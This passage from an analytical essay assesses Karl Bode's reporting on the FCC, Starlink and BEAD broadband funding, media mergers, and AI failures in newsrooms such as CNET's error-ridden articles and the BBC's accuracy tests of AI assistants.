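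Bode attributes the defeat to an industry smear campaign. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023), two groups alone had spent at least $420,000 on ads against Sohn. One was the conservative American Accountability Foundation. The other, co-founded by a former Democratic senator, told rural voters that she was wrong for them. Bode identifies the former senator as Heidi Heitkamp and calls her an industry lobbyist. But such groups don't have to name their donors, and nobody has shown how much of the money came from telecom or media companies. The Fraternal Order of Police also opposed Sohn, for its own reasons.

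Sohn's opponents had arguments that Bode's story leaves out. She had been involved with Locast, a nonprofit that streamed local television and lost a copyright fight with the broadcasters. Locast owed them $32 million, but around the time of her nomination they settled for a few hundred thousand. The Senate Republican Leader (2023) asked whether she was "cashing in favors" from companies she would regulate. Sohn promised to recuse herself from some matters, and no one produced evidence of a favor, but it was still a fair question to ask someone nominated to regulate broadcasters.

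Sohn had also given money to four Democratic senators' campaigns while her nomination was pending, according to The Washington Times (2023). One of the four, Cortez Masto, opposed the nomination anyway.

Manchin said he opposed Sohn because she was partisan, citing her online posts and her work with "far-left groups". Sohn had called Fox News "state-sponsored propaganda" on Twitter. Bode replies that Manchin had voted for Pai, who was no less partisan. This shows that Manchin was inconsistent, but not who was behind his opposition. In his reporting, Bode also gives the Democrats a large share of the blame, because Biden nominated her late, the Senate leadership did not round up votes, and her would-be colleagues at the FCC kept quiet. A White House official told the Washington Post that the administration had "worked tirelessly" for her.

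Bode expected the search for a replacement to drag on "indefinitely" and leave the FCC unable to do much before the 2024 election. But by 23 May he was writing in The Daily Dot about a new and safer nominee, Anna Gomez, whom the Senate confirmed that September. He was closer to right about the consequences. The FCC did not vote to restore net neutrality until April 2024, and two months later the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, a decision that doomed the new rules. Courts would have been friendlier for a while to rules passed in 2021 or 2022, but the same decision would have exposed those rules to a new challenge.

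### Starlink and the $42.5 billion

In October 2024 Donald Trump told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the government was spending a fortune on cables to rural homes and had not connected a single person. Rogan suggested buying everyone a Starlink terminal instead. They were talking about BEAD, a $42.5 billion program that Congress created in 2021 to bring broadband to places without it. Bode responded to their comments a few days later on the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's podcast.

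Bode called Starlink a great improvement on older satellite service and a good option after a hurricane, when the wires are down, but he said it could not grow enough to meet the country's needs, even with the maximum number of satellites. Each satellite has a fixed amount of capacity, which everyone beneath it shares. Bode thought Starlink could serve "five to 10 million people" before it had to slow connections or restrict heavy uses such as 4K video. He wanted fiber to go as far as possible, then wireless, with satellites for whoever was left.

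He gave the figure from memory and named no study. His host, Christopher Mitchell, gave rougher but more useful numbers. If a satellite can handle about 10 gigabits per second and 3,000 to 4,000 connections at once, each connection gets around 3 Mbps when everybody is online. A 4K film needs about 15 Mbps, so one satellite could carry fewer than 700 streams at once. People don't all watch at the same time and newer satellites carry more, but the calculation shows why Starlink struggles in crowded counties even though it works well in sparsely populated ones.

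The slowdown has not happened so far. Starlink reported more than two million US customers in mid-2025, or around five million people at about two and a half per household, which is the bottom of Bode's range. Yet the share of its customers getting the FCC's standard speed has more than doubled from 17.4 percent in early 2025, because SpaceX, Starlink's owner, was adding satellite capacity faster than customers were using it up. More than half of customers still get less than the standard speed, which supports Bode's view that Starlink is no substitute for fiber, but his upper limit looks too low. New Street's forecast for satellite's market share would mean roughly nine million households, or more than 20 million people, although Starlink would share them with Amazon's rival service.

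Bode also defended BEAD's slow start. During Trump's first term, the FCC had promised money from an earlier rural fund to companies without properly checking that they could build what they offered, and many of them defaulted. BEAD's managers wanted better maps and vetting first. Bode blamed most of the delay on the bad maps left by the earlier FCC, whose members included Brendan Carr. The maps explain some of the delay, but the FCC published new ones in November 2022, a year after Congress passed the program. Trump was right that BEAD had still not connected anyone two years after that.

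In October 2024, Bode said the money would start flowing "in the spring" of 2025. Instead, the new administration rewrote the rules that June. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency in charge, dropped the preference for fiber and made states rerun their bidding with cost as the main test. Fiber still won most of the locations, but satellites won many more than they would have under the old rules. The agency expected the new plans to leave about $21 billion of the $42.5 billion unspent. Bode could not have known who would win the election, but he was too sure of the timetable.

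California had until 1 November 2026 to accept its share. If it took the money, it could not enforce its own internet regulations for 14 years, according to Dayen (2026) in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*. Trendacosta and Liu (2026), writing on behalf of the EFF in *California*, warned that the ban would cover net neutrality, broadband affordability laws and some public safety rules.

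California accepted the broadband money but rejected the condition that it stop enforcing its net neutrality law. Johnson (2026), in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*, reported on 3 November that the state would stand by the law. California has told the NTIA that it does not believe it has to stop enforcing it, according to Law360's *Calif. OK With Broadband Rules, But Not Net Neutrality Limits*. If the NTIA prevails, AT&T and the others will be free of the law that Bode credits with restraining them, and it will be possible to see whether he was right.

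## From media mergers to AI in newsrooms

AT&T also drew Bode from telecom into media criticism. The phone companies he covered wanted a share of the television and advertising business that ran over their lines. Verizon bought AOL in 2015 and Yahoo in 2017. AT&T paid about $85 billion for Time Warner, which owned HBO, CNN and the Warner Bros. studio, and completed the purchase in June 2018 after the Justice Department sued to stop it and lost. Less than three years later, AT&T gave up and announced that the business would merge with Discovery, a cable channel company.

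Bode treats this as the standard example of media consolidation, the merging of news and entertainment companies under fewer, larger owners. In *The Hulk Hates Fascist Media Consolidation*, Bode (2026) calls such deals "always harmful" and puts much of the blame on debt. A buyer borrows to pay for the deal, and the merged company then cuts staff and raises prices to repay the loan.

That account of Warner is plausible, but his layoff figure is vague. A 2021 Techdirt headline that he links to paired 50,000 layoffs with AT&T's media experiment alone. In March 2026 Bode gave "more than 50,000" as the result of every Warner merger since AOL's in 2001. Both figures could be right only if the other mergers caused few layoffs, but he blames those for mass layoffs too. AT&T was also losing landline and satellite television customers, so it would probably have cut jobs even if it had bought nothing.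 Bode also doesn't compare merged companies with media companies that stayed independent through the same years, which he would need to do to support "always."

The next deal is Paramount's $111 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, which a lawsuit by 12 states was holding up in August 2026. A Los Angeles County study found that the deal could put 10,000 or more jobs at risk. In a post on Techdirt's *Brunchlords stories* page, Bode wrote that Warner's chief executive, David Zaslav, received $165 million in 2025 and would get about $550 million more if the deal closed. "Brunchlord" is Bode's word for media and technology executives who keep rising despite failure. Shareholders may see Zaslav's record differently, because his latest stock sale works out at $28 a share, compared with roughly $24 when the company began trading in 2022. That is a poor return over four years, but not the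 collapse Bode's account might suggest.

### "CEO said a thing!"

Bode thinks the press helps such executives by repeating what they say. In *"CEO Said A Thing!" Journalism*, published by the end of March 2026, he defines the practice in the title as passing on an executive's claim without context, correction or challenge. Reporters who do this never call an independent expert or mention the executive's earlier broken promises. They also never check later whether the claim came true, especially if the executive made it before a merger. He says he first noticed the habit as a telecom reporter, when mainstream stories left out that broadband companies were monopolies.

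His evidence is mostly headlines, which don't show whether the articles challenge the claims. In *CEO said a thing!*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies, praised the piece. One reader there agreed with the premise but doubted that most journalists were involved.

### The argument about AI

The first Techdirt post on AI in a newsroom seems to be *CNET Insiders Say Tech Outlet Softened Coverage To Please Advertisers*, from early 2023. The post introduces the AI affair at CNET, a technology news site, for readers who "hadn't seen" it, which suggests that Techdirt hadn't covered it before. Much of the post is about employees telling The Verge that CNET's owner, Red Ventures, had pressed them to change stories and reviews to suit advertisers. The post treats AI as another way of putting revenue ahead of readers.

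By July 2023, Bode had set out his full argument about AI in newsrooms. Advertising pays for clicks, so a cheap article that ranks well on Google can earn as much as a careful one. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text to generate text, make cheap articles even cheaper. Bode often calls them "language learning models". Managers adopt them to save labor, often without telling staff or readers, and nobody checks the results properly. Techdirt's *‘AI’ Journalism Continues To Be A Lazy, Error-Prone Mess* (2023) concludes that "the problem is often the humans, not the technology". In *G/O Media Execs Full Speed Ahead On Injecting Half-Cooked ‘AI’*, also from July, Bode expected the technology to become "very useful" for writing and editing simple material.

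Executives' own statements gave some evidence of their motives. The chief financial officer of the newspaper chain Gannett told investors that AI could "create efficiencies" and help save at least $220 million a year, Gizmodo reported. Investors rewarded BuzzFeed's plan to use OpenAI's software before anyone knew whether it worked, and the company's stock more than doubled after the news, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Managers denied that they wanted to replace people. Jim Spanfeller, chief executive of Gizmodo's owner, G/O Media, said the goal was "to hire more journalists", but his staff learned that AI-written stories were coming on the day they ran.

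AI did not start the layoffs, though. CNN and Gannett were already cutting jobs at the end of 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared, which fits Bode's account of AI making an existing problem worse. Poynter (2023) reported 20,324 media job cuts in the first eleven months of 2023, but that total doesn't separate jobs lost to AI from jobs lost to falling advertising.

### CNET's 77 articles

CNET began publishing AI-written personal finance articles in November 2022 under the byline "CNET Money Staff". The Verge reported that readers had to click to find the note about automation, and that few employees outside the money team knew how the system worked. One article gave a year's earnings on a $10,000 deposit at 3 percent interest as $10,300 instead of $300.

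CNET at first assured readers that a human editor had checked every article. Futurism had already reported factual errors when its *CNET's AI Journalist Appears to Have Committed Extensive Plagiarism* (2023) presented evidence of copying. CNET published its own review on 25 January, according to The Decoder's *CNET sets new guardrails for AI-generated content* (2023). It had corrected 41 of the 77 articles. Editor-in-chief Connie Guglielmo wrote that a small number needed substantial corrections and others had minor faults, such as transposed numbers or incomplete company names.

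Bode repeatedly wrote that more than half of the articles had "significant errors". More than half did have errors, but CNET said most of the errors were small. CNET had an obvious reason to play them down, but Bode offers no count of his own.

His evidence about the managers is stronger. A person who had attended an internal meeting told The Verge that the managers were "well aware" that the tool plagiarized and made things up. The Verge also found that the tool wrote faster than people but that its work took much longer to edit. Bode concluded that the project cost more than it saved. That may be true, but the passage he quotes doesn't include total costs or savings.

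The slow editing also complicates his verdict. An LLM writes a false sentence as smoothly as a true one, so editors lose the clumsy phrasing that is often a sign of a mistake. If CNET's editors did check every article, some of the blame belongs to the technology. The managers failed more clearly later, when the company already knew what to look for. In June 2023 CNET promised that AI would never produce an entire story on its own. Within weeks Bankrate, another Red Ventures site, published AI articles with wrong figures for local incomes and house prices.

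The damage to CNET's reputation outlasted the experiment. By March 2024 Wikipedia's editors had stopped rating the site as "generally reliable", a decision Bode welcomed on Techdirt.

### "Insights" at the Los Angeles Times

Patrick Soon-Shiong, a billionaire who made his fortune in medicine, bought the Los Angeles Times in 2018. In March 2025 the paper introduced Insights, an AI tool that rated the political leaning of opinion pieces and listed opposing views underneath. No editor reviewed the tool's text before it appeared. Soon-Shiong wrote in a public letter that "more varied viewpoints" would help readers.

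The tool caused trouble almost immediately. Gustavo Arellano wrote a column urging Anaheim to remember its history with the Ku Klux Klan, and the tool added that some local accounts had presented the Klan of the 1920s more as white Protestants' response to social change than as a hate movement. The paper removed the added text. On Techdirt, Bode described the episode as the AI correcting a column about the Klan. Arellano said the AI's statement was accurate, because people in Orange County had long played down the Klan in this way.

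So the sentence was defensible as local history, but in a list of alternative views it looked to readers like a defense of the Klan. A tool that must present another side to every column will do so for this one too. An editor would probably have seen the problem, but Soon-Shiong had chosen not to use one. Bode's criticism holds up well on this point.

He also argued that the tool would reflect its owner's biases, noting that its response to a piece critical of AI was to warn that regulation "risks stifling innovation". But any tool that lists objections to such a piece would probably include that one, whoever owned the paper. Showing the owner's bias would require comparing how the tool treats left-wing and right-wing columns. Bode called it "delusional" to think an LLM could detect and fix bias in an article at all, a criticism of the technology more than of managers.

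The case doesn't fit the first step of his argument very well either, because Soon-Shiong bought the paper from a newspaper chain, which left the chain smaller. The New York Times fits even less well. *The New York Times Is Simply Not A Credible Newspaper* (Bode, 2026) presents the Times as the main symbol of a press ruined by consolidation and advertising, yet one family controls the company and it earns most of its money from subscriptions.

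Other publishers had similar embarrassments. Gannett paused AI-written reports on high school sports in 2023 after readers mocked them. Sports Illustrated removed product reviews credited to people who didn't exist, and its publisher blamed a contractor. Hoodline, a network of local news sites, put invented names on stories written with AI. Bode also counts Microsoft's MSN news site among the AI failures, but Scientific American argues that the site's garbled obituary of the basketball player Brandon Hunter probably came from a much older kind of software than an LLM, one that disguises copied text by swapping in synonyms.

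### How well AI assistants report the news

In February 2025 the BBC published a test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. It gave the assistants access to its website and asked them 100 questions about the news. BBC journalists who knew the subjects rated the answers. As Bode reported on Techdirt, they found significant problems in just over half and factual errors in about a fifth. Some answers altered quotations from BBC articles or made them up.

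The lower figure is the better measure of falsehood, because "significant problems" also included missing context and opinion presented as fact. The BBC has an interest in the result, since these assistants compete with it for readers. It also tested products that answer the public directly, whereas a newsroom can have an editor check a model's output before publishing it.

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a larger version of the test in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers from the same four assistants. They found significant problems in 45 percent of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20 percent. The drop from just over half doesn't reliably measure progress, because the broadcasters and languages had changed. Neither test covers the models on sale in late 2026.

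A real example of the same problem came in December 2024, when Apple's AI summaries of phone notifications made it look as if BBC News had reported that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing an insurance executive, had shot himself. Apple switched off the summaries for news the next month. Bode blamed the error on technology companies' hurry to impress Wall Street. His account of newsroom cost-cutting can't explain it, because no media owner was involved.

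### Telecom arguments about AI products

In two 2026 posts, Bode applied what he had learned about ISPs to AI. The first, in March, was about the FCC chairman's plan to restrict foreign call centers. Bode expected AI to cause some of the coming telecom layoffs, but he blamed "a huge amount" of them on mergers. He acknowledged that AI might improve parts of customer service. But a company whose customers can't leave has little reason to spend the savings on better service, so he predicted "a badly automated broken industry". His reasoning is sound but incomplete. He gave no figures for how many jobs AI or mergers would eliminate, and employers can easily blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

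The second, a July post on Techdirt's *Automation stories* page, was about Meta's smart glasses, which can make the voice of the person opposite louder in a noisy room. Meta limited this feature to three hours a month unless the owner paid for a $19.99 subscription. A Verge reporter turned off the internet connection and the feature kept working, which showed that it ran on the glasses without using Meta's servers. Meta replied that most people would never reach the limit, a defense much like the one Time Warner Cable and Comcast had given for their usage caps.

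The technical half of the comparison is convincing, because running the feature for a fourth hour costs Meta practically nothing, just as a late-night download costs a cable company very little. Meta still has to pay for developing the feature, but a monthly time limit is an odd way to recover a fixed cost. The economic half is weaker. Bode had always argued that ISPs could impose caps because their customers had nowhere else to go, but nobody needs smart glasses. He noticed this himself and joked that companies are supposed to capture the market before they add surcharges. He called the limit "enshittification", Cory Doctorow's word for the way platforms get worse for users as their owners seek more profit. If buyers can choose other glasses or none, Meta may find its limit harder to keep than Comcast found its data caps.

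### Masnick and the uses that work

Mike Masnick, who founded Techdirt, also blames executives but thinks much more highly of the tools. In a June 2026 post on the site's *Llms stories* page, he called them "powerful and important" and said they work best for people who choose to use them. He criticized chief executives who order everyone to use AI and companies that rank employees by how much they use it. He argued that an executive can build a working prototype in an afternoon without ever seeing the security and legal work that a real product needs. He expects companies that replace large numbers of staff with LLMs to regret it, and he thinks most companies that blame AI for layoffs are covering up earlier overhiring.

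Masnick has also tested the tools on his own work. For *How Close Can AI Get To Writing A Techdirt Post?*, in early 2026, he gave a model ten of his favorite articles, a guide to his style, a court ruling and detailed instructions. He judged the draft "decent", with a weak ending, but thought writing the instructions and fixing the text would use up most of the time saved. He writes his posts himself and uses AI as an editor. When it flagged the ending of his post about the test as weak, he added a conclusion.

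The Associated Press has been automating company earnings reports for more than a decade, and by 2015 it was producing over 3,000 a quarter, about ten times as many as its staff had written. The software inserted figures from a database into set phrases, which left little room for invented facts. CNET's articles looked just as routine, but its tool generated the wording itself instead of filling in set phrases.

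These examples support Bode's view that results depend heavily on how managers use the technology. Bode grants in a sentence or two that AI is useful and spends the rest of his posts on failures, so readers learn little about how a good newsroom would use it. Masnick's experiment covers only one writer judging his own work, but it shows where the tool helped and where it didn't.

### The bubble and superintelligence

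In early 2025 Bode wrote that LLMs were "failing to accomplish even the bare basics". He could point to the BBC's results, and he added that the models would improve. The claim is out of date in late 2026 as a general description of AI. Masnick now assumes that an executive with no engineering team can use Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to produce working software. Accuracy in news is a narrower question, and a model that writes good software can still misquote an article.

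Bode also wrote in 2025 that the AI bubble "is going to pop". It hasn't so far. Thompson (2026), in *‘Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question.’*, cited a forecast of more than $700 billion in private AI spending for the year and argued that the evidence for a bubble had become both stronger and weaker. Prof G Media noted that corporate spending on AI had grown thirteenfold in a year, which suggests real demand, but that AI companies and their suppliers were also financing one another, as companies did before the dot-com crash.

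Bode gave no date, so his prediction can't yet be proven wrong, and by July 2026 he was calling a bubble only "likely". A crash would not show whether the technology works, since people kept using the internet after many internet companies went bankrupt in the years after 2000.

Bode treats superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, mainly as a sales pitch. In 2025 he complained that companies like OpenAI had promised something close to a "sentient superintelligence" and delivered unreliable products. His 2026 piece on executives' claims includes a headline in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicts superintelligence within the year. Bode doesn't discuss in these posts whether such a system could cause a catastrophe. He writes instead about harms that companies are already causing, such as layoffs, false news and surveillance.
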